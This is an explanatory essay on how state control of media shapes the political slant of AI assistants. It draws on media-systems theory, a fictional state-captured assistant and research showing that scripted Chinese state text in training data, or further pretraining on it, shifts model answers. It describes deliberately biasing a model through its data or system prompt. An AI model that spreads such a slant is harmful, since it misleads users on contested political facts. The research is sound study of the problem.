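# National and ideological alignment of language models, compared with media systems

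## Media systems research and how it applies to AI assistants

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on a very large body of earlier text. An AI assistant is a product that combines a language model with instructions, filters and often web search to answer users in conversation. People now ask assistants about wars, borders, elections and rulers, and governments and political parties hold positions on all of these.

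Some language models are nationally aligned, meaning that their answers on contested matters lean toward the position of one state, either because someone designed them that way or because their training text leaned that way. Others lean toward a political camp within a country. Ownership, public money, regulation and the choice of training text can all contribute, and researchers have studied the same relations in the press since the 1950s. Their unit of study is the media system, meaning a country's news organisations and the laws, owners, markets and professional norms that shape them.

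### Comparing media systems

Fred Siebert, Theodore Peterson and Wilbur Schramm made the best-known early attempt to compare media systems in *Four Theories of the Press* (1956). They argued that the press differs between countries because it reflects the political order around it, and they sorted the world's press by four doctrines. Under the authoritarian doctrine, the press serves the ruler, who licenses and censors it. Under the libertarian doctrine, private owners run the press in an open market of opinion. The social responsibility doctrine keeps private ownership but adds a duty to inform the public fairly. Under the Soviet communist doctrine, the press is an instrument of the ruling party.

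*Four Theories of the Press* (Siebert, Peterson and Schramm, 1956) remained in textbooks for decades. In *Comparing Media Systems*, Hallin and Mancini (2004) argued that its scheme should be abandoned because it compared the ideas used to justify press systems without examining how those systems work. It also drew nearly all its material from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Western Europe fitted several of its doctrines at once, since it had party newspapers, public broadcasters, press subsidies and a French state television service that answered to de Gaulle's Ministry of Information. Hallin and Mancini instead compared institutions in 18 democracies of Western Europe and North America along four dimensions: the development of the press market, political parallelism, journalistic professionalism and the role of the state.

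Newspaper circulation varies widely between countries. In 2000, Norwegian newspapers sold about 720 copies per thousand adults, while Greek newspapers sold about 78. Papers in southern Europe addressed a small, politically active elite, seldom made a profit and often took subsidies from political actors. Circulation matters to the study of politics because an outlet that cannot support itself through sales and advertising needs a patron.

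Political parallelism is the degree to which news organisations mirror the political divisions of their country. Denmark in the early twentieth century is the extreme case, with four newspapers in each town, one for each major party. Such one-to-one ties have become rare, so Hallin and Mancini also consider the slant of the content, organisational links to parties, unions or churches, whether journalists' careers follow their politics, whether audiences sort themselves by party, and whether journalists set out to persuade. A German reader can still place the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* right of centre and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* left of it. *Hungary 2026* (CMPF, 2026), a country report from the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom in Florence, finds a high level of political parallelism in the Hungarian market since the early 1990s.

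Political variety can exist across outlets or within them. External pluralism means that different outlets represent different camps, so a reader must consult several to find the full range of views. Internal pluralism, in the sense Hallin and Mancini mostly use, means that each outlet avoids ties to any camp and tries to balance its content. Both ideas apply fairly easily to AI. A country whose users chose between a left-wing and a right-wing assistant would have external pluralism. A single assistant that set out the rival positions on a disputed question would practise internal pluralism.

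In broadcasting, it also matters who appoints the managers. Hallin and Mancini describe four models for governing public broadcasters. In the government model, the government or the parliamentary majority controls the broadcaster directly, as in France under de Gaulle. In the professional model, of which the BBC is the standard example, broadcasters run the organisation and politicians are kept at a distance. In the parliamentary model, political parties share out the posts. In Italy in the 1980s, the Christian Democrats had the first channel of the public broadcaster RAI, the secular parties the second and the Communists the third. The civic model also gives seats to unions, churches and business associations, as German broadcasting councils do. All four models involve a public body, but the degree of government influence varies so much between them that a researcher can infer little from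 public ownership alone.

Journalistic professionalism means that journalists control their own work, hold to norms they share across employers, and see themselves as serving the public. Instrumentalisation, at the other end of the scale, means that a politician, party or businessperson uses an outlet to intervene in politics. For example, an industrialist may keep a loss-making newspaper for years because friendly coverage of a minister helps to win public contracts. Instrumentalisation can survive a change of regime. In *Comparative Research, System Change, and the Complexity of Media Systems*, Hallin (2020) writes that the left-wing populist governments of Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Argentina set out to break oligarchic owners' hold on the media, but arguably ended up reproducing the old patterns with different people in power.

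The state's role includes censorship, subsidies, ownership, licensing, media law and the government's position as a main supplier of news. The press can be free even where this role is large. The Scandinavian countries, for example, have paid generous press subsidies while their laws protected newspapers from interference.

Hallin and Mancini derive three models from the way these dimensions tend to cluster. Italy is close to the Polarized Pluralist Model, which has low newspaper sales, political parties closely involved in the media, weaker professionalism and a strong state role. Sweden illustrates the Democratic Corporatist Model, in which a mass press, partly rooted in parties and popular movements, developed alongside strong professional norms and an active state with legally limited powers. The United States illustrates the Liberal Model, in which the market dominates, most newspapers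 claim to be neutral and the state has a smaller role. All three models are ideal types that real countries fit only roughly.

The United States has moved furthest from its description. Efrat Nechushtai argued in 2018 that the rise of partisan media had turned the country into a "polarized liberal" hybrid. Hallin sees some merit in that but offers another reading, that whether commercial media are neutral or partisan depends largely on the market. A few large outlets competing for everyone avoid taking sides, while many small ones use political identity to capture a niche, as American cable channels and radio stations did. If the same holds for assistants, a crowded market would produce more openly partisan products than one with two or three sellers.

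### How states control news

Governments that want their own account of events to prevail have two main tools, flooding and removal. Flooding means publishing so much approved text in so many places that readers see it first. Removal means deleting critical text or hindering access to it, by blocking sites or punishing writers. Margaret Roberts described both in *Censored* (2018), her book on China, and stressed that requiring a little extra time or effort is enough to keep most readers away from a page.

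*Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025), a survey of state and public media in 170 countries, gives examples of state-approved text crossing borders. The *Jakarta Post* circulates content from *China Daily*, and the Cambodian outlet Fresh News republishes material from the Chinese state agency Xinhua in English and Khmer. Governments also suppress text by imprisoning journalists. Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2026) counted 48 journalists in prison in Russia in April 2026. Spreading approved text and suppressing other text both change what language models learn from, even where the officials responsible have only human readers in mind.

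Outlets stand at very different distances from their governments, and State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*, a typology from a think tank called the Media and Journalism Research Center, measures that distance with three criteria:

- **Funding.** An outlet counts as predominantly state-funded if direct state support makes up at least 50% of its annual budget.
- **Ownership and governance.** The government owns a majority of the outlet, or appoints a majority of its board on political grounds.
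- **Editorial control.** Journalists cannot make editorial decisions independently, whether because of their owners and funders or because of pressure from officials and allied companies.

Editorial control is the hardest of these to establish. Dragomir and Jasin start with annual reports and laws, then use press coverage, academic studies, and interviews with local experts and journalists (363 for the 2025 edition). In some countries they also analyse samples of election or conflict coverage for patterns such as missing opposition voices.

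The answers on the three criteria combine into seven levels. The two examples of captured media below come from *The State of State Media* (Dragomir and Söderström, 2022), and the other examples reflect the 2025 classification.

| Level | State funding predominates | State owns or appoints | State controls coverage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Controlled | yes | yes | yes | Xinhua, China |
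| Captured Public or State Managed | no | yes | yes | Channel One, Russia (2022) |
| Captured Private | dependence through state contracts or advertising | no | yes | KESMA, Hungary (2022) |
| Independent State Funded and Managed | yes | yes | no | Polish Television |
| Independent State Funded | yes | no | no | Teleradio-Moldova |
| Independent State Managed | no | yes | no | NHK, Japan |
| Independent Public | safeguards insulate the budget | safeguards insulate the board | no | KBS, South Korea |

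Funding alone doesn't show whether a government controls an outlet. Advertising paid for most of Channel One in 2022, but the channel still followed the government's line. KESMA, a foundation that ran around 500 Hungarian outlets at the time, was not formally state-owned. Both are examples of media capture, in which people in government and allied businesses together take over outlets for their own ends. *For a Democracy, It Is Vital to Be Able to Tell Facts* (2022), a Review of Democracy interview with one of the typology's creators, lists four components of full capture: control of regulation, use of public money to steer the media, control of the state media, and takeover of private outlets.

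In the top three rows, the government determines the editorial line, which is the feature that matters most to a reader. All of these outlets are state-controlled media in a broad sense, whoever owns or funds them. Public-service media have public funding or a public mandate, but their editors are independent of the government. An outlet can move between these two categories quickly. Dragomir and Jasin reclassified Voice of America's parent agency as State Controlled in 2025, after the Trump administration took direct control of it.

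State Media Monitor's *Global Study* (2026) counts 588 state and public media entries in 168 jurisdictions and classes 493 of them, or 83.8%, as controlled or captured. The database covers media with some tie to a state and excludes ordinary private outlets, so this percentage does not measure how much of the world's news governments control.

The usual measure of press freedom for whole countries is RSF's World Press Freedom Index, which ranks 180 countries and territories each year on the political, economic, legal, social and security conditions for journalism. According to the German broadcaster DW, RSF defines press freedom as journalists' ability to produce and spread news in the public interest without interference or threats to their safety. In the 2026 index, Norway ranks first, the United States 64th (down seven places), Russia 172nd, China 178th and Eritrea last. RSF places 52.2%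 of countries in its two worst categories, up from 13.7% in 2002.

A country's press freedom rank is a poor guide to any single outlet there, but country-level and outlet-level measures broadly agree. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that countries where state media receive a larger share of news traffic tend to have less press freedom. Waight and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that media freedom also correlates with language models' answers.

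### Where a line enters an assistant

A political line can enter an assistant at five points, and each has a rough counterpart in a news organisation.

| Point of entry | What happens there | Counterpart in a news organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents | Everything the staff read before they were hired |
| Post-training | Developers train the model further on examples or ratings of good answers, including when to decline | The training of recruits and the promotion of those who fit the house line |
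| System prompt | The operator gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message | The editor's briefing to the newsroom |
| Output filter | A separate program checks the question or the draft answer and may block or replace it | The censor who reads copy before it goes to print |
| Retrieval | The assistant fetches documents at the time of the question and bases its answer on them | The news agencies whose copy the paper reprints |

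In pretraining, a model learns facts and phrasing together. If most documents in a language describe a disputed territory as part of one country, that description becomes the model's most likely continuation, even if no engineer intended it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, looked for state media in large public web collections of the kind developers use for pretraining. They took a list of outlets and their levels of control from State Media Monitor and searched the collections for the outlets' web addresses. For most of their analysis, they combined the three levels with government control of coverage into one group and the four independent levels into another.

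Post-training uses far less text and changes behaviour more directly. Developers show the model questions with the answers they want, or reward it for answers that raters prefer, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. Li and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a small amount of ideologically slanted material at this stage shifted a model's positions, including on topics the material did not cover. Developers can also use post-training to teach refusal, in which the assistant declines, deflects or returns a fixed text instead of addressing the question.

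The system prompt and the output filter leave the model itself unchanged. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, much as an editor can change the day's instructions, while a change to the pretraining data takes effect only after retraining. A filter can be as crude as a list of names or phrases that trigger a fixed reply. When a company releases an open-weight model, others can download, run and alter its parameters, which contain the effects of pretraining and post-training. The company's system prompt and filter usually stay on its servers, so the same model, run on a private computer, may answer a question that the official app declines.

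Retrieval can give a model text that may not have been in its training data. To test the influence of such text, Li and colleagues gave models state media articles as background for questions about territorial disputes. A country's articles shifted answers toward that country's claims, and its English-language articles, which are written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. Similarly, a newspaper that relies on one agency for its foreign coverage can reproduce that agency's slant even if its own reporters are independent.

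The five points differ politically in who can act on them. The developer or operator controls post-training, system prompts and filters, so a government that wants to use them must own, pay, persuade or compel a company. Outsiders can also influence pretraining data and retrieval. A state can publish text in bulk and let web crawlers and search engines collect it, which may affect assistants in countries where that state has no authority. Flooding works through these two points. Removal can happen at all five, from a censor deleting a web page before any crawler finds it to a filter stopping a finished answer.

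### An invented assistant

State Media Monitor's criteria were made for newsrooms. The fictional case of Lumen, an assistant from the invented country of Arvania, shows how they might apply to an AI company.

Lumen's company spends 100 million a year, of which 55 million is a government subsidy. This exceeds the 50% threshold, so the company is predominantly state-funded. Its founders own 80% of the shares, and the ministry of communications appoints only two of the seven board members, so the state does not control its governance. However, the ministry sends the company a monthly list of subjects, including the president's health and a border dispute. The company adds the list to Lumen's system prompt and output filter, and users who ask about those subjects get a fixed sentence. The state therefore has editorial control. Lumen is equivalent to a Captured Private outlet because it is privately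 owned but depends on state money and the state controls its answers.

Small changes to the facts would change Lumen's classification. If the government bought 60% of the shares and kept sending the list, Lumen would be State Controlled. If the lists stopped and no other pressure replaced them, it would be Independent State Funded, though the subsidy would remain a risk. A single call from the ministry would not qualify as capture, because State Media Monitor requires persistent and systemic control.

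The subsidy would appear in an annual report and the board seats in the company's statutes, but the monthly list would probably not be public. To find it, a researcher would need an informant, a leak or an audit, in which the researcher asks one or more assistants a fixed set of questions and scores the answers.

Now suppose that the lists have stopped and that most of the Arvanian text on the web comes from the state news agency. Lumen learned Arvanian from that text and still describes the border dispute in the agency's terms. The company is editorially independent by every measure of control, yet its users read the government's account. The typology has no level for this case because it classifies organisations by who controls them. Judging an assistant therefore also requires measuring its answers, and the two results may differ.

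### Objections to the comparison

Hallin and Mancini built their framework on 18 Western democracies and warned that it would need considerable adaptation almost everywhere else. China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are not among the 18. Political parallelism is particularly hard to apply outside the original countries because it presupposes political groups that compete in public. Hallin and Mancini addressed this problem in a 2012 edited volume, *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World*. In it, Yuezhi Zhao described a Chinese press with structural ties to a single party, and Katrin Voltmer pointed out that political conflict in many countries runs along religious, ethnic or regional lines and has little to do with left and right. The editors responded by splitting the concept into external pluralism, which is the differences in partisan tendency between outlets,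 and the degree to which the media intervene in politics at all.

Other researchers have tested and extended the framework. Hallin and Mancini's review, *Ten Years After 'Comparing Media Systems'* (2017), covers attempts to quantify the concepts and to check the grouping of the original 18 countries. *Rethinking Hallin and Mancini Beyond the West* (Castro Herrero, Humprecht and colleagues, 2017) applies an extended version to 11 EU members in Central and Eastern Europe. *Comparing Media Systems* (Labio-Bernal and Rubira-García, 2024) introduces a journal issue with studies of Turkey, Armenia and South Africa, among others. For Latin America, Hallin points to a "captured liberal" model, which Manuel Guerrero and Mireya Márquez-Ramírez proposed in 2014. State Media Monitor's typology avoids much of the difficulty because its criteria do not depend on competing parties.

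An assistant also has no body of journalists. Professionalism restrains a media owner because reporters can refuse an assignment, resign or tell a rival paper what happened, and a language model does none of these. In *Going with the Mainstream*, Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026) accept that AI lacks autonomous agency but find it useful to treat a model as a "synthetic journalist". They put questions from an international survey of journalists to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared its replies with those of journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany. The replies were closest to those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers have a background in television, and further from those of right-leaning journalists, part-time journalists and journalists without a degree. So a model can reproduce the values that journalists profess in a survey. This does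 not show whether anything in an AI company resists an owner as newsrooms sometimes do, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that the survey replies predict how the model would handle news.

A third difficulty is that a newspaper mostly serves one country, while a single model may answer users in a hundred. Hallin and Mancini left Luxembourg out of their study partly because much of its media system addresses audiences in neighbouring countries, and most large assistants would raise the same problem. In 2020, when other scholars were asking whether globalisation and digital media had made the national media system obsolete as a unit of analysis, Hallin argued that they had not. He describes a system as a set of interrelated parts, which can differ from one another and change over time, and he counts the technology companies that run digital platforms among its central parts. International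 broadcasters such as Russia's RT and the BBC are a partial precedent, since they have long addressed audiences abroad. But they usually have a recognisable home government or public mandate, whereas an assistant may combine a model from one country, an operator from another and search results from a third.

A newspaper's coverage is public, so rivals and critics can read it and researchers can sample what readers actually received. An assistant answers each user privately. Outsiders cannot see the millions of answers it gave yesterday, and the next user may get a different answer after changing the language or a few words of the question. Users also choose the subject, so an assistant can follow a government's line on a massacre for years without ever raising the massacre itself. Auditors of assistants have to generate their own samples, and their results hold for the questions, languages,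 dates and model versions they chose.

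## How state-controlled news enters the training data of commercial models

Most public debate about political influence on AI concerns who owns AI companies, who regulates them and what they train their models to decline. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) examines how governments that control the press might influence models without going through those companies. These governments shape the text on the public web, AI companies train on that text, and the resulting models may lean toward those governments even if an American company built them. The paper combines six studies. Five trace this process for China, and the sixth looks for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

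| Study | Test | Data or models | Date of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for Chinese state text in a public training collection | CulturaX | March–April 2024 |
| 2 | Completion of phrases from state text | GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet | January 2025 |
| 3 | Further pretraining on state text | Llama 2 13B | March 2024–January 2025 |
| 4 | The same questions in Chinese and English | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet | November 2023–May 2024 |
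| 5 | Real users' questions in Chinese and English | GPT and Claude models | September 2024 |
| 6 | Questions about 37 countries in English and the national language | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet | January–February 2025 |

All the commercial models in the table are versions from 2023 and 2024.

### Scripted news on the Chinese web

Waight and colleagues use the term state-coordinated media for news text that a state scripts or curates, wherever it appears. They avoid "propaganda" because people often use that word to discredit their opponents' media. For China they assembled two collections. One holds 530,694 articles that the central government directed party and commercial newspapers to print between 2012 and 2022. Members of the team had identified these articles in earlier work by tracing them to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo,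 an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Alibaba developed it, reportedly with the Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party.

The researchers then looked for this text in CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages drawn from Common Crawl, a public web archive and one of the largest sources of training text. The Chinese portion of CulturaX has 189 million documents. The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above it and judged that at least 85.6% involved copying, either one from the other or both from a common source.

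About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

To show that 1.64% is a lot, Waight and colleagues note that it is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio slightly overstates the difference because it compares copied state text with a count of Wikipedia web addresses. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as for state text, the ratio fell to about 12.

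Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include the websites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction. Some of the matches are copies, since many web pages combine items from several places. But Chinese officials and newspapers also use fixed formulas for political subjects, and these formulas spread to sites that nobody ordered to print them. The researchers think this spread probably accounts for more of the matches than the crawling of newspapers that carry the scripts. The 1.64% therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and most of the matching pages are not reprints of official articles.

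OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. But models memorise some passages that recur often in training, and the second study used this to test for state-coordinated text in the training data. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, gave each model the first ten words and asked it to continue. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 40% of its characters.

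The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for 1,000 phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web. This is a demanding comparison, because the 1,000 phrases included the disclaimers that Chinese sites routinely attach to reprinted articles. One memorised state phrase combines the party slogans "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and "Two Upholds".

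The state phrases were statistically less predictable than the comparison phrases, which makes it less likely that the models guessed them without having memorised them. The finding also held for thirty-word phrases and for paragraphs drawn at random from scripted articles. The paragraph result matters most because it suggests that the training data included whole articles as well as slogans in general circulation.

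### Training a small model on scripted news

Finding state text in the data does not establish that it changes any answers. The ideal test would be to train a large commercial model twice, once with the state text and once without it, which is far too expensive for academics. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents of three kinds:

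- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- a random sample of general Chinese web text without state-coordinated documents.

Each version then went through the same English post-training so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training.

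After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state news and general web text also pushed answers in that direction, but less strongly. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both said yes. The version trained on unscripted state news said no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

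The most informative comparison in this experiment is between the two kinds of state news. The government controlled both and they covered similar events, so the difference in their effects is likely due to the scripting. The comparison with the original model is harder to interpret, because that model had been trained on hardly any Chinese and almost any Chinese text would have changed it.

The effect carried over more strongly to languages that share more of their writing with simplified Chinese. A model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and traditional Chinese and Japanese share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Among the other languages, scripted news shifted answers most in these two and less in Korean. It also shifted answers in English, but the effect was strongest in Chinese.

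One of the journal's referees objected that the experiment doesn't resemble commercial training. Companies train their models on an enormous mix of state, neutral and critical text, while the researchers trained this small model on nearly uniform text. The researchers answered that state text makes up a fairly large part of Chinese web text about leaders and institutions. They conceded that no one outside the companies can reproduce commercial training, and said the experiment shows a plausible mechanism. They also acknowledged that text used late in training has a stronger effect on a model, which gave the state articles extra weight.

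### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned a pro-government slant from Chinese text, their answers in Chinese should be more favourable to the Chinese government than their answers to the same questions in English. In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing the original language of either. For questions about China, they chose the answer first given in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers had registered the questions and the design in advance, so they couldn't select questions based on the results.

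A larger comparison used one language model to judge other models' answers to 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judge rated the answer in Chinese as more favourable to the country in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was wider for the more capable model from each company. Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear pattern. Several models' answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, which would fit with training on Chinese news that treats both governments as friends.

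GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, which could have biased the verdicts. The researchers had three people label a sample of the pairs and used the majority verdicts to correct for the judges' errors, and the estimates barely changed. All these percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable but not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were only slightly more favourable every time would score 100%.

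Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the fifth study took 822 questions mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Another 130 came from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on nearly 75% of the WildChat questions for Claude 3 Sonnet and around 68% for GPT-4o.

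An estimated 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about politics. In a sample of 98 of these, nearly half the users wanted the assistant to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion. Any slant in what the assistant writes can end up in a text under the user's own name.

### Thirty-seven countries

To test the idea outside China, the researchers needed languages whose web text comes mainly from one media system. Turkmen fits because its web text comes largely from Turkmenistan, so if control of the press affects models at all, the effect should appear in answers in Turkmen. Spanish does not fit because a model's Spanish answer about Cuba draws on newspapers in Madrid, Bogotá and Mexico City, which the Cuban government does not control.

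The researchers therefore chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, and dropped languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. That left 37 countries, from Norway and Japan to Vietnam and Tajikistan. A few languages match their country only loosely, such as Hindi for India and Afrikaans for South Africa, because both countries also have large English-language presses.

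Each model in *State Media Influences LLM Responses* answered about 134 questions per country, in both English and the national language, about the country, its institutions and its leaders. The researchers measured press freedom by averaging each country's 2022 and 2023 scores from Reporters Without Borders (RSF). The lower the score, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this happened 75% of the time for countries in RSF's worst category and 54% for those in its best. For countries with the freest press, the GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the national language than in English.

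A side study in the paper's supplement looks at childhood vaccination, a subject that has little to do with state media. It supports the idea that a country's institutions show up more in a model's answers when the country has a larger share of the language's speakers. When asked in a country's language for the right age for a vaccine dose, models mostly gave the age in the American schedule. Where the country's official schedule differed, Waight and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o gave the local age about 8% of the time if the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and 16.8% of the time if it had 98%.

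### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. By the time it came out, the companies had essentially retired the models it audited, as the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). They reran the audits on models current in spring 2026 and published the results on a companion website. Across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers in the national language was -0.89. A value of -1 would mean that the countries fall exactly on a descending line.

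*Cross-National Audit*, the page for this part of the replication, lists nine models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.3. A panel of six models judged most of the answers. Unlike the paper, the replication leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, so percentages from the two are not strictly comparable. The exclusion affects some models much more than others, since DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

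*Model Audit* found that all nine models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was more favourable in 59% of comparisons, but only because its English answers already described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing answers between languages cannot reveal a slant that is equally strong in both.

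The newer models had higher rates than the older ones on the phrase-completion test. Part of the increase may come from a change in procedure. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers instructed the newer models to continue the text directly without comment, but reused the older models' original completions.

### Other explanations for the language gap

Only the Llama experiment changed a model's training data. The comparisons of Chinese and English answers are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question. They show that switching to Chinese changes the answer, but not why. The study of 37 countries and its replication are correlational. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that none of the studies proves the claim alone. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any other explanation does.

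Ordinary patriotism is the most obvious alternative explanation. Chinese-language writers may describe China more warmly than English-language writers do, without any instruction from officials. If patriotism explained the whole gap, Danish should favour Denmark and Finnish should favour Finland in the same way, but in the freest countries the gap was absent or reversed. The difference between scripted and unscripted news in the Llama experiment is also evidence against this explanation. Patriotism could still be stronger in countries with a controlled press, partly because of that control, and these data cannot separate the effect of patriotism from the effect of press control.

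Much English-language journalism about Turkmenistan or Vietnam comes from foreign reporters who are critical of those governments, so a gap between a model's English and Vietnamese answers could reflect harsh answers in English as much as flattering ones in Vietnamese. Waight and colleagues repeated the 37-country study using some of the questions and replacing English with Spanish, then Chinese. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the reference language.

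Models might also be blander, and so more polite about everyone, in languages they know poorly. Turkmen, Tajik and Uzbek are scarce on the web, and all three are spoken in countries with low press freedom. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. In those answers, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, though the languages of the less free countries did lean somewhat toward China. The check used only about 30 questions per language, so it weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. The gap is also large in Chinese, which models know fairly well.

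The referee who criticised the Llama experiment also found the main result unsurprising, because everyone knows that models reflect their training data. The researchers disagreed, because several factors might have eliminated the influence of state media. A model uses largely the same parameters for all languages, post-training in one language carries over to others, and American companies presumably do not train their models to admire authoritarian governments. The researchers regard the size of the remaining influence as their contribution.

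The six studies do not determine how much of the effect comes from flooding and how much from removal. The difference matters in practice because a company can delete scripted articles from its training data but cannot add reports that censors prevented anyone from writing.

### Publishers' crawler blocks

The supply of independent news in training data has been shrinking. To audit public web collections, Li and colleagues built WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. In the English crawls, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of all state and public media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

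The controlled share rose in two steps. Around 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady, which raised the controlled share from about 40% to about 60%. The share rose steeply again from late 2024, when the number of pages from controlled outlets hardly changed but the number from independent broadcasters fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers opting out of web crawlers. A website can use a small text file to ask crawlers to stay away, and many news organisations now do this to keep AI companies from using their work without payment.

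The 93% is a share of state and public media only, so it excludes private newspapers. All the outlets in the audit together made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in between. Multiplying the shares gives a rise for controlled outlets from roughly 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, and a fall for independent public-service outlets from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets therefore came to dominate the category mainly because the independent ones nearly disappeared.

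The share of state-controlled news also depends on which year's labels are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, so pages that Voice of America published in 2014 count as controlled, although its parent agency was reclassified only in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. The "controlled" category now includes outlets of governments with opposing views, such as Radio Free Asia and Xinhua.

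State media make up a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. A high share doesn't necessarily mean government control, because the pages counted for Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%) come entirely from independent public broadcasters. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% in the *Nature* paper. The two studies examined different collections and used different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues searched for the text wherever it had spread.

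Public collections like these are an imperfect guide to commercial training data, since companies can buy licences from publishers or run their own crawlers. But publishers' incentives favour state media in commercial data too. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets have not faced the same financial pressure as independent newspapers and often leave their pages free to read. Independent publishers have commercial reasons to put up paywalls, block crawlers and sue. As they withdraw, state-approved accounts make up a larger share of the news in the training data.

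### Influence without control of the company

By State Media Monitor's criteria, the Chinese government does not control OpenAI or Anthropic, because it does not fund them, appoint their boards or decide what their models may say. Their models' answers in Chinese are still slanted in its favor, though less than those of a model that a government regulates directly. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions.

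The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. Governments that control their media often meet all of these conditions, and some probably met them long before language models existed. The researchers have no evidence that any government tried to influence models in the past, but they expect attempts from now on as more people turn to assistants for information.

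Companies could close the gap between languages without addressing its cause, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Filtering the training data is hard because only about 12% of the 3.1 million matching Chinese documents were on known government or news sites. A company that excluded all of those sites would still train on most of the documents.

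## China: assistants under censorship law

Since 2023, the Chinese government has extended the kind of control it already had over newspapers and social media to companies that offer assistants to the public in China. It also influences American models, though it has no authority over the companies that make them.

### The interim measures

In July 2023 the government issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, including patriotism and harmony. It also prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, encourages separatism, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image.

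*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 article by Pan and Xu in *PNAS Nexus*, describes the procedure for releasing a service to the public. Under Article 17, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must first pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the filing in 2024. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

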